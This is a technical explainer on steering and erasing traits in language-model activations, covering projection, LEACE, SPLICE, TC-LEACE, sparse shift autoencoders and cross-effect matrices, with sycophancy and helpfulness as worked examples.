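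Projection can even create a side effect. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, flattery added (1, 0) and helpfulness added (1, 1). Later layers read flattery from the first number minus the second and helpfulness from the second number alone, so steering with (1, 0) had no side effect. Projecting (1, 1) out of (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which still raises flattery by 1 but now lowers helpfulness by 0.5. To avoid a side effect, a steering direction has to be perpendicular to the direction from which later layers *read* the other trait. That direction, here (0, 1), can differ from the one the trait adds, here (1, 1).

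### How a remainder can reverse its effect

Suppose that steering by one unit of *c* raises sycophancy by 0.3, that one unit of *p* raises it by 0.8, and that effects are linear. After rescaling to length one, the compliance remainder has the effect

(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.8 = −0.225.

Both original directions increase sycophancy, but the remainder reduces it. The rescaled remainder equals 1.25·*c* − 0.75·*p*, so steering with it adds compliance and reduces positive emotion. The added compliance raises sycophancy by 0.375, and the loss of positive emotion lowers it by 0.6.

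The sign reverses whenever the effect of *c* is positive but smaller than the cosine times the effect of *p*. The more two directions overlap, the more easily this happens to the weaker one, while the stronger one keeps its sign. In this example, the positive-emotion remainder has an effect of 0.775, almost as large as before the removal.

### An experiment on positive emotion and compliance

An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 found a reversal of this kind. Earlier work at Anthropic had linked directions for happy and loving emotions to sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters suspected that the real cause was approval-seeking mixed in with positive emotion, and tested this in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B.

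The experimenters generated 600 short stories for each emotion and averaged the models' activations over them, after removing the main directions in which activations varied across neutral stories. The positive-emotion direction combined happy, loving and proud, and the compliance direction combined approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. The experimenters then projected each direction out of the other and steered at layer 40 with both the original directions and what remained of them after projection. They tested steering on 100 prompts containing delusions, bad business ideas, pseudoscience and similar claims, and a judge model labelled each reply for sycophancy and tone.

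Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering with the whole compliance direction raised these rates to about 80% and 62%. The positive-emotion remainder also raised sycophancy in both models, but the compliance remainder lowered it. Replies stayed warm. Qwen showed a similar pattern when the user pushed back in a second turn. The researchers concluded that, in this linear decomposition, approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy.

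In Qwen, the compliance remainder reduced sycophancy by only about two prompts in a hundred, to about 18%. It is safer to say that compliance lost its effect there than that the effect reversed. Still, the loss of a 60-point effect after projection needs an explanation.

The arithmetic above could supply one. If we take the reported cosines as the overlap between the two directions, the compliance remainder has no effect when compliance is 0.74 times as strong as positive emotion in Qwen, or 0.72 times in Gemma. This comparison makes more sense in log-odds, because percentages level off near 100. On that scale, at the strengths where compliance gave 80% sycophancy in Qwen and 62% in Gemma, the whole positive-emotion direction would have to give about 91% and 79% for the compliance remainder to have no effect. If it gave more, the compliance remainder should lower sycophancy. The arithmetic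 also predicts that the positive-emotion remainder still raises sycophancy, as it did.

If this is the explanation, approval-seeking may still contribute to sycophancy, because the remainder both adds compliance and reduces positive emotion. The warm tone of the replies is some evidence against this, since less positive emotion should make them cooler, but the added compliance may make them warmer and offset that. A useful control would be a direction that is unrelated to compliance but has the same cosine similarity to positive emotion. If its remainder also lowered sycophancy, the reversal would have little to do with compliance.

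Noise in the directions is a less likely explanation. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. When they used eight stories for each side of a pair, two directions computed independently for the same pair had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories, the cosine was above 0.99, which implies that noise made up less than 1% of the squared length. Removing the shared part of two directions with a cosine of 0.74 leaves 45% of the squared length, so noise would make up only 1–2% of the remainder. But at a cosine of 0.98, 4% would be left, and the same noise could account for about a seventh of it.

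Scherbakov and colleagues also point out that a concept's direction depends partly on the opposite chosen for it. Compliance compared with defiance might overlap with positive emotion more or less than compliance compared with indifference does, which would also change what is left after removing the overlap.

### Angles depend on the inner product

The ordinary cosine gives every entry of an activation the same weight. Researchers often prefer to measure the angle after **whitening**, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions. In the two-number example, suppose the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Whitening halves the first number, which turns *p* into (0.5, 0) and *c* into (0.3, 0.8). The cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and the shared part falls from 36% of the squared length to 12%. If the variances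 are swapped, the cosine rises to 0.83 and the shared part to 69%.

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the **inner product**, the rule for multiplying two directions that determines lengths and angles. For two directions *u* and *v*, the ordinary rule is *u*ᵀ*v*, and whitening uses *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, where Σ is the covariance of the activations. For any two directions that aren't parallel, some inner product makes them perpendicular. So a cosine of zero is informative only if the researcher had a reason to choose that inner product before computing the cosine.

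Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not determine the angles between directions. In its last step, a model multiplies the final activation by an output vector for each word in its vocabulary. Doubling the first number of every output vector and halving the first number of every final activation leaves all the products unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions even though the angles have changed.

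Park and colleagues therefore proposed a **causal inner product**, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They derived a family of suitable inner products by assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn randomly from the vocabulary. They used the simplest member, the inverse covariance of the output vectors, but had no principle for preferring it to the others.

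In LLaMA-2 7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Steering from male to female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". The theory behind this inner product distinguishes the direction for reading a concept from the direction for steering it, and requires each steering direction to be perpendicular to the reading directions of the other concepts. The inner product converts one kind of direction into the other.

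Finding that directions are nearly perpendicular is weak support for the theory, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that after whitening, joy and sadness also look perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. So do categories of random words, and even concepts in an untrained model. This is partly because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.016.

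*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 contrasts between languages in three models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The remaining overlaps may be more informative, because they followed known similarities between languages, a pattern that whitening alone would not produce.

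*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports a stricter test, which replaced the inner product's special directions with random ones but kept the same amounts of stretching. The task was to transfer concept directions between languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. The real inner product beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of comparisons, and the randomised version did so in 51.0%, so the directions that the theory singles out brought no measurable benefit for this task. The test does not directly address whether the inner product gives the right angle between two traits.

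The theory is difficult to apply to sycophancy because it defines a concept by pairs of single words, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that sycophancy has no obvious pairs. Park and colleagues also make no claim about intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. A sensible precaution is to report overlaps under both the ordinary and the whitened inner product and test by steering whether the difference matters.

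### Erasing a trait from the activations

Projection can also remove a trait's direction from every activation, so that later layers cannot use that direction to detect the trait. Researchers call this **concept erasure**. *Null It Out (2020)* introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail to detect the concept. One round is rarely enough because other directions often carry some of the same information.

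The choice of direction matters, however. In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush (2022)* found that removing the difference in means a single time worked about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE (2023)* explains why this works by proving that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. For the usual measures of error, replacing each activation with the average for its group (with or without the concept) cannot increase a linear classifier's error. If the two averages are equal, the classifier cannot tell the groups apart after this replacement.

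Of the many edits that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean square. It whitens the activations, removes the difference between the averages, and reverses the whitening. According to *MidSteer (2026)*, projecting out a steering direction gives the same result when activations average zero and vary equally in all directions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so projection usually changes them more than necessary.

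LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers and the data used to compute the edit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the activations of four image models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes. A linear probe then scored exactly 0.5, or chance, on the data used to compute the edit, but a small neural network still detected the erased attribute in new images, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

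### Why erasing one trait damages the other

When labels are correlated, the difference in means for one trait contains part of the other trait, and erasure removes that part too. In the earlier example of 100 answers with a correlation of 0.8, the difference in means for sycophancy is (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0). Erasing this direction leaves one number for each answer, the second entry minus 0.8 times the first.

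| Answer | Count | Activation before | Number left after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic and helpful | 45 | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Neither | 45 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Only helpful | 5 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Only sycophantic | 5 | (1, 0) | −0.8 |

The erasure worked as intended, since sycophantic and plain answers now both average 0.1. But the gap between helpful and unhelpful answers has shrunk from 1 to 0.36, and the two largest groups are almost indistinguishable. Sycophancy also remains visible among equally helpful answers, since sycophantic answers are exactly 0.8 lower than plain ones in both the helpful and the unhelpful group.

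He and colleagues proved that no linear edit avoids this conflict. Suppose a score separates helpful from unhelpful answers by one unit and contains no other information about sycophancy. Sycophantic answers would then average 0.8 higher than the others because more of them are helpful. Erasure requires the two averages to be equal, so the score must either stop measuring helpfulness or offset the difference by penalising sycophantic answers. A nonlinear version of the proof shows that if an edit makes activations independent of one trait but keeps information about a correlated trait, the first trait must remain detectable among examples with the same value of the second. More powerful methods, such as those in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering (2026)*, therefore face the same trade-off.

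Iterative projection can do more damage. When the labels are this strongly correlated, a classifier trained to detect sycophancy may rely entirely on helpfulness. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection (2022)* explains that the first round would then remove helpfulness and leave sycophancy untouched. A drop in helpfulness after "erasing sycophancy" therefore doesn't show that the model's helpfulness depended on sycophancy.

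### Keeping one trait while erasing the other

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method that erases one trait while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and another trait. In the example, SPLICE multiplies the remaining number by 1/0.36, or about 2.8, which restores the gap between helpful and unhelpful answers to 1. This multiplier equals the variance inflation factor for these labels and has a similar drawback. The ten answers with only one trait move far from the rest, to 2.8 and −2.2, and any noise also grows by a factor of about 2.8.

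Stretching adds no information. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its coefficients makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE. The difference between the two methods matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it does in steering.

One experiment applied LEACE and SPLICE to the final layer of Llama models, trying to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) while keeping facts about gender (waitresses are women). In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a word's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6, and a one-unit rise in its factual score multiplied them by 15.7. LEACE reduced these factors to 0.85 and 12.1. SPLICE reduced the first to 0.79 but increased the second to 24.3. In Llama 3 8B, the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLICE. SPLICE left a stronger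 factual effect than LEACE in both models, but preserving the covariance did not keep behaviour constant. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers.

TC-LEACE, a method from He and colleagues, removes the difference between examples with and without the unwanted trait separately within each level of the trait to be kept. In the example with 100 answers, that difference is (1, 0) among both helpful and unhelpful answers, and removing it leaves helpfulness intact. Because the labels are correlated, a linear classifier can still use helpfulness to guess sycophancy fairly well, but it can't get any more information about sycophancy from the activations.

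They tried this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the trait to keep was a collapsed lung and the trait to erase was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The two traits were associated about as strongly as those in the example. The table gives scores for one of the image models, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung with a linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
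| Detecting a collapsed lung with a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the damage to the linear probe, and both methods hid the tube about equally badly. The third row includes attacks by neural networks, against which neither method offers a guarantee. On the facial attributes, TC-LEACE had an advantage only for strongly associated pairs, and over all 85 pairs the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

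The method also depends on having examples in which one concept appears without the other. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which left about 100 for estimating a direction with 768 entries.

The methods compare as follows. All the guarantees apply only to linear classifiers and to the data used for fitting.

| Method | What it guarantees | What can go wrong with correlated traits |
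|---|---|---|
| Iterative null-space projection | Makes the trait progressively harder to detect | May remove the other trait first |
| Removing the difference in means | The trait is undetectable overall | Weakens the other trait; the erased trait stays detectable among examples with the same value of the other |
| LEACE | Same, with the smallest possible change | Same |
| SPLICE | The trait is undetectable overall, and covariance with the other trait is unchanged | Magnifies noise; the erased trait stays detectable among examples with the same value of the other |
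| TC-LEACE | The trait is undetectable among examples with the same value of the other trait | The trait stays predictable through the other; needs enough dissociating cases |

A developer who steers a model can also decide in advance which trait keeps the shared part. *RASteer (2026)* does this for image generators, reducing the part of an erasure direction that overlaps with the directions of concepts the developer wants to keep. In a language model, the same approach would protect helpfulness but leave some sycophancy in place. A developer who cared more about removing sycophancy should remove the shared part too, even though the model would lose some helpfulness.

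## Learning separate concepts from pairs of texts without labels

SPLICE and TC-LEACE need labels for both traits, so they can protect only traits that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and if every trait had its own feature, a developer could switch off the one for sycophancy and leave the rest alone. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that each trait gets its own feature. A variant that learns from the differences between texts does guarantee it, but only under conditions that are hard to meet when traits are correlated.

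### Why ordinary features are not unique

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values between runs. With 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in GPT-2, a much smaller model. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, if features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 count as the same. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

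The features in this smaller group still covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but the runs divided it along different axes. Most of these features were rare, responded to things like punctuation and word fragments, and contributed little to reconstruction. A feature for sycophancy might well be more stable.

However, stable features don't guarantee that the same features will be active on a given input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some sets of features, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well but activate different features on the same input. In Pythia-160M, matched features from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, yet of all the features active in either run on a given input, only about 40% were active in both. They also gave conditions under which both the features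 and their activations are nearly unique, including that no two concepts always occur together.

Correlation causes problems well before that point, because a sparse autoencoder favours descriptions with few active features. In the example of 100 answers, 45 are sycophantic and helpful, 45 are neither, and 5 have each trait alone. One feature per trait gives 100 active features, two for each answer with both traits and one for each of the ten with only one. Adding a third feature for the combination reduces the total to 55 and still reconstructs every answer exactly. The sycophancy feature would then be active on only 5 of the 50 sycophantic answers, so switching it off would not change the other 45.

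Limiting the number of features creates a different fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated concepts into one feature. In a toy model with two weakly correlated concepts, an autoencoder with a single feature mixed them unless the penalty on activity was high, while one with enough features separated them. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixing declined as the number of features increased from 128 to 65,536, but never disappeared. But adding features also makes it more likely that a specific feature displaces a general one, so that a feature for American cities, for example, stays inactive on "Detroit".

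*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that concepts can be fully recovered when they are so rare that they almost never occur together, but sycophancy and helpfulness do not meet this condition.

### Explaining the difference between two texts

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder on pairs of texts. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the shape and the object, which are the same in both texts, and leaves only the changes in attractiveness, colour and texture to explain.

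Let *d* be the difference between the two activations. If concept *i* changes by an amount *cᵢ*, and each unit of change adds the direction *aᵢ*, then

d = c₁·a₁ + c₂·a₂ + … + cₙ·aₙ.

A **sparse shift autoencoder** has an encoder *E*, which estimates the changes from *d*, and a decoder *D*, which rebuilds *d* from those estimates. Both are linear apart from a constant. Training looks for the *E* and *D* that

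minimise the average of |d − D(E(d))|², while the average number of non-zero entries in E(d) stays at or below a limit.

In the theory, the limit equals the true average number of concepts that change in a pair. A count is hard to optimise, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the entries' absolute values. They choose the limit by checking how closely runs with different starting values agree.

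The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The model represents concepts linearly. Changing a concept by a given amount shifts the activation in the same way whatever else the text contains.
2. No changing concept's direction is a combination of the others. The directions may overlap, but there cannot be more changing concepts than entries in the activation.
3. The changes are varied enough to cover every concept. Helpfulness must not, for example, always change by exactly twice as much as sycophancy.
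4. Concepts sometimes vary apart. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must between them include a change in every other concept. When several concepts change together, the sizes of their changes must also vary continuously, with no fixed relation between them.

With the first three assumptions and no limit on the number of changes, the method recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture. Suppose sycophancy has the direction (1, 0) and helpfulness has (0, 1). An autoencoder that learned (1, 1) and (1, −1) would still reconstruct every difference perfectly, since (1, 0) is half their sum. But steering along (1, 1) raises both traits, and (1, −1) raises sycophancy while lowering helpfulness. To undo the mixture, a researcher would need pairs known to differ in only one trait, which is the kind of supervision the method is supposed to replace.

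With the fourth assumption and the limit added, only the order and scale of the directions remain unknown. A developer doesn't know in advance which direction represents sycophancy, or whether adding it makes the model more or less sycophantic, but can find out by steering with each direction in turn and reading the output.

### When two traits vary apart

The first half of the fourth assumption doesn't require any trait to change on its own. Suppose a third of the pairs change sycophancy and helpfulness, a third change helpfulness and length, and a third change sycophancy and length. The pairs that leave sycophancy unchanged change both helpfulness and length, and the same holds for the other two traits, so the condition is met.

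Suppose instead that the first kind of pair changes S and H, the second changes only L, and the third changes all three traits. Only the second kind leaves S unchanged, and it leaves H unchanged too. The condition fails because S and H always change together.

The table shows why this matters by comparing the number of non-zero entries that two encoders produce. The correct encoder's entries are the changes in S, H and L, while the mixed encoder's first entry is the change in S plus the change in H.

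| Data | Traits that change | Correct encoder | Mixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition met | S, H | 2 | 2 |
| | H, L | 2 | 3 |
| | S, L | 2 | 2 |
| | *Average* | *2* | *2.33* |
| Condition fails | S, H | 2 | 2 |
| | L | 1 | 1 |
| | S, H, L | 3 | 3 |
| | *Average* | *2* | *2* |

In the first dataset, a limit of 2 excludes the mixed encoder. In the second, both encoders satisfy the limit and reconstruct the data equally well, so training may produce either. The mixed encoder's direction for helpfulness would be the true helpfulness direction minus the sycophancy direction, so steering towards helpfulness would also reduce sycophancy. In this example, the mixed encoder would still learn length as a separate concept.

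The condition comes from *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* by Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), who studied models trained on many tasks that each depend on only a few features. They conjectured that without the condition, some groups of features would stay entangled while others separate.

### The trouble with yes-or-no traits

The second half of the fourth assumption fails if a trait is either present or absent, with no degrees in between. Among random pairs of the 100 answers in the example, both traits differ in 41% of pairs, one differs in 18%, and neither differs in 41%. The correct directions, *a* for sycophancy and *b* for helpfulness, therefore need an average of 1.00 non-zero entries per pair.

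The directions *a* + *b* and *b* need only 0.69. By far the most common change is that both traits appear or disappear together, and the combined direction represents this with one entry. A mixed solution therefore reconstructs everything and easily satisfies the limit, even though the data include pairs that change each trait alone. The sum of absolute values, which the method limits in practice, is also lower for the mixture, at 0.90 versus 1.00 if all directions have length one.

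If the traits are yes-or-no and each applies to half the answers, the mixture needs fewer entries than the correct directions whenever the correlation between the labels is above one third. The problem goes away if the model represents the traits by degrees and the sizes of the two changes vary freely, because *a* + *b* alone can then almost never represent a change in both traits.

### What the experiments found

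Joshi and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. With ten concepts, up to seven of which changed in a pair, the estimated changes had an average correlation of 0.993 with the true ones, compared with 0.769 for a baseline autoencoder.

They then used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. In one set of word pairs, the two words differed in gender, language or both, in equal numbers, as in "brother" and "sister" or "Hen" and "Coq". Another set translated words between English and either French or German. The researchers also used existing benchmarks for sycophancy and refusal. The scores below are average correlations between each label and the learned entry that matches it best, so 1 is perfect. The last column gives the scores for a probe trained with labels.

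| Model | Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Public sparse autoencoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| | French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| | Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-70M | Gender and language | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | French or German | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| | Sycophancy | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
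| | Refusal | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The largest advantage is on the French and German pairs in Gemma, but on the same pairs in Pythia the advantage over the public autoencoder almost disappears. Joshi and colleagues present these pairs as a test of correlated concepts, but each pair changes only one of the two concepts, so the set doesn't test concepts that change together. The gender and language pairs are closer to the problem of sycophancy and helpfulness, and the gains on them are small in both models.

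For sycophancy, the method did better than the public autoencoder in Gemma and worse in Pythia. The probe was nearly perfect in both, so it is probably the better choice when labels are available. The sycophancy benchmark has no labels for helpfulness, so even a score of 1 would not show that the learned direction excludes helpfulness.

The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly one entry per changing concept. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so in the language experiments the autoencoder had as many entries as the activation. In a separate check on the gender and language pairs, the score was 0.99 with the right number of entries and 0.70 with too many. But steering became more accurate with more entries, and Joshi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the lower score reflects greater entanglement. Mueller and colleagues, who include two of the method's developers,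 found that its scores held steady as two concepts became more correlated.

Joshi and colleagues also steered Gemma as it continued sentences about stereotypically male professions, such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Their gender direction produced mostly female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the public autoencoder's direction did. They used gender labels to pick out their direction, so this use of the method was not label-free. They counted only gendered words, so any other effects of the steering are unknown.

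### Using differences in behaviour instead

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues sort a model's responses into classes, for example by how likely the model is to refuse, and look for the concepts that have to change to move a response from one class to another. The classes can come from grouping the model's own output probabilities, so nobody needs to label the concepts.

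Their method assumes that the log-odds of one class over another depend linearly on the concepts. It also assumes that for each concept there is some pair of classes where changing that concept can move some example from one class to the other, but changing any other single concept never can. Training compresses the activation to a few numbers that predict the class, under the constraint that for each pair of classes, some two examples differ in just one of these numbers. Training for prediction alone would recover the concepts only up to a linear mixture, but with the constraint, only their order and scale remain undetermined.

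Goyal and colleagues tested this on short biographies, with simulated answers to whether the person earned a six-figure salary. The answers depended on occupation and, for middle-income occupations, also on gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned numbers scored 0.86 on a measure of how far each reflected only one concept. A baseline trained to reconstruct its input and predict the class, without the extra requirement, scored 0.05. The best pair of features from a public sparse autoencoder scored 0.76, even though the researchers used the true labels to choose them. However, the researchers designed the simulated answers to satisfy the assumptions.

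With real refusals, the method produced two numbers that Goyal and colleagues interpreted as the harmfulness and the topic of the request. They had no known answer to compare these with, and they acknowledge that the assumption about single concepts is hard to verify.

Applying the method to sycophancy would require choosing the classes carefully, because two classes, such as agreeing and disagreeing, form only one pair and can isolate only one concept. A researcher could sort feedback on an essay into four classes, by whether it overpraises the essay and whether it explains the main flaw. Some pairs of classes would then differ in only one of these traits, but sorting the feedback this way amounts to labelling both.

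### Whether real answers meet the conditions

Joshi and colleagues suggest forming pairs from any two texts in a dataset, but this seems optimistic for model answers. Two random answers differ in topic, tone, vocabulary and much else, possibly in more concepts than the activation has entries. They also rarely have the same length, and the method needs some pairs in which length doesn't change. Two answers to the same prompt are a better choice because they share a topic.

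Even then, traits may change together. When Bohacek and colleagues had a model rewrite replies to be more sycophantic, flattery, eagerness and positive sentiment all rose. If these three traits changed together in every pair, the method could return any mixture of them. To avoid this, a researcher could ask for rewrites that change two traits at a time, in different combinations. This is easier than changing only one trait, but someone would still have to check a sample of the pairs by hand.

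The arithmetic replies from the experiments on agreement and correctness meet half of the fourth assumption. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, replies of 5 and 6 differ in both agreement and correctness. Other pairs from the four-cell grid differ in the truth of the user's claim and in either agreement or correctness. Every pair differs in two of the three variables, as do the pairs that meet the condition for S, H and L.

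But all three variables are yes-or-no. If the four kinds of reply are equally common, the correct directions need two non-zero entries for every pair of different kinds, while three mixed directions (agreement plus correctness, agreement plus truth, and correctness plus truth) need only 1.5 on average. The guarantee could still apply if the model represents something more graded, such as its confidence in the answer.

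Traits that are partly the same by definition cause a more lasting problem. Suppose raters count misleading the user as unhelpful. Making a reply more sycophantic then always makes it less helpful, although a reply can become more helpful without any change in sycophancy, for example by being clearer. No pair changes sycophancy while leaving helpfulness unchanged, so the condition fails one way only. Working through the entries as before shows that the method would recover a clean direction for helpfulness, but its direction for sycophancy could contain any amount of helpfulness. A developer who wants to steer against sycophancy needs the sycophancy direction to be the clean one.

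The method recovers the concepts the model represents, which may not match the words people use. Joshi and colleagues note that a model might represent one named concept with two components. If the model stores sycophantic agreement as agreement plus error, a successful separation would give a direction for each of those two and none for sycophancy.

The linearity assumption fails if the effect of one trait depends on another. Suppose becoming sycophantic shifts a plain answer by (1, 0) but a helpful answer by (0.6, 0.5). No single direction fits both shifts, so the autoencoder must either make some error or use an extra entry for sycophancy in helpful answers. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the assumption holds, because an autoencoder with as many entries as the activation can reconstruct almost anything. Joshi and colleagues worked mainly with the last layer, where linearity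 has better theoretical support, but researchers often steer in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, their steered activations matched the intended ones best at the last layer and almost as well around layers 13 to 15.

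## Steering one trait and measuring the others

To test whether a direction controls only one trait, however the direction was found, a researcher can steer along it and measure the other traits too. Repeating this for each trait gives a **cross-effect matrix**, with a row for each trait steered and a column for each trait measured. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the rest are side effects.

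### Selectivity, independence and additivity

Suppose a researcher steers a model first towards sycophancy and then towards helpfulness, and each time measures how much the log-odds of both traits change (the logarithm of the odds that a trait is present).

| Trait steered | Change in sycophancy | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 1.0 | 1.5 |

**Selectivity** compares the entries along a row. Mueller and colleagues define it as the size of the intended effect divided by the total size of the side effects. It is 2.0/0.5 = 4 for the sycophancy direction and 1.5/1.0 = 1.5 for the helpfulness direction.

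**Independence** compares the entries down a column. It is the effect of a trait's own direction divided by the total effect of the other directions on that trait. Independence is 2.0/1.0, or 2, for sycophancy and 1.5/0.5, or 3, for helpfulness. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy without changing anything else needs high selectivity in the first row, while one who wants to steer other traits without changing sycophancy needs high independence in the first column.

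Both formulas leave out the signs of the effects, so the scores don't show that, in the example, steering towards sycophancy makes the model less helpful but steering towards helpfulness makes it more sycophantic. The scores also depend on how many traits the researcher measures. If every side effect is a tenth as large as the intended effect, selectivity is 10 with one other trait and about 1.1 with nine other traits.

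Two interventions are **additive** if applying them together changes each trait by the sum of their separate effects. If steering both traits at once raises sycophancy by 3.0 and helpfulness by 1.0, the column totals, the effects are additive even though each intervention also affects the other trait. Interventions can also be selective without being additive. Two mild interventions might each affect only their own trait, yet together push the model far enough to produce gibberish.

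Additive side effects are easier to manage because a developer can cancel them, provided that effects also grow in proportion to strength. Steering against sycophancy at 0.86 times the original strength and against helpfulness at 0.29 times lowers sycophancy by 2.0 and leaves helpfulness unchanged. But this becomes impractical when the rows are nearly proportional, which is another case of collinearity, this time between the effects of interventions. With rows of (2.0, 1.5) and (1.6, 1.3), the same result would take 13 and 15 times the original strengths, in opposite directions.

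### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues measured all three quantities on sentences that they generated from a grammar, so they knew every label exactly. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They ran 382,459 training sentences through two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. They varied how strongly science correlated with positive sentiment in the training sentences, but the concepts were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

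The researchers first scored how well the single best feature for each concept value, such as "past tense", tracked that value in the test sentences. Probes did best by a wide margin. Their scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training data and fell sharply from 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders scored lower than probes at most correlations, but their scores stayed stable up to 1.0. The results were similar when the researchers correlated past tense with passive voice instead.

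A second set of scores measured how features and concepts matched up. Most autoencoder features helped predict only one concept, which gave high scores for disentanglement, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features almost perfectly. However, each concept was spread over many features. When the number of features a classifier could use was limited, raising the limit beyond about ten generally brought little improvement.

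Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective because the disentanglement scores were high. They set the best feature for each concept value to five times its largest activation in the training data, then used a probe on the final layer to measure the change in every concept value. The table gives average scores.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
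|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Each score adds up side effects on seven to nine other values, so steering looks less selective than it was. A change of tense counts twice, as a rise in "past" and a fall in "present". A selectivity of 0.29 means that a typical side effect was roughly 40% as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means roughly 15%. Steering was still far from selective. A few features did better, and the best one in each setting scored between 0.36 and 1.29.

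Correlated training data was probably not the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and reduced it in two.

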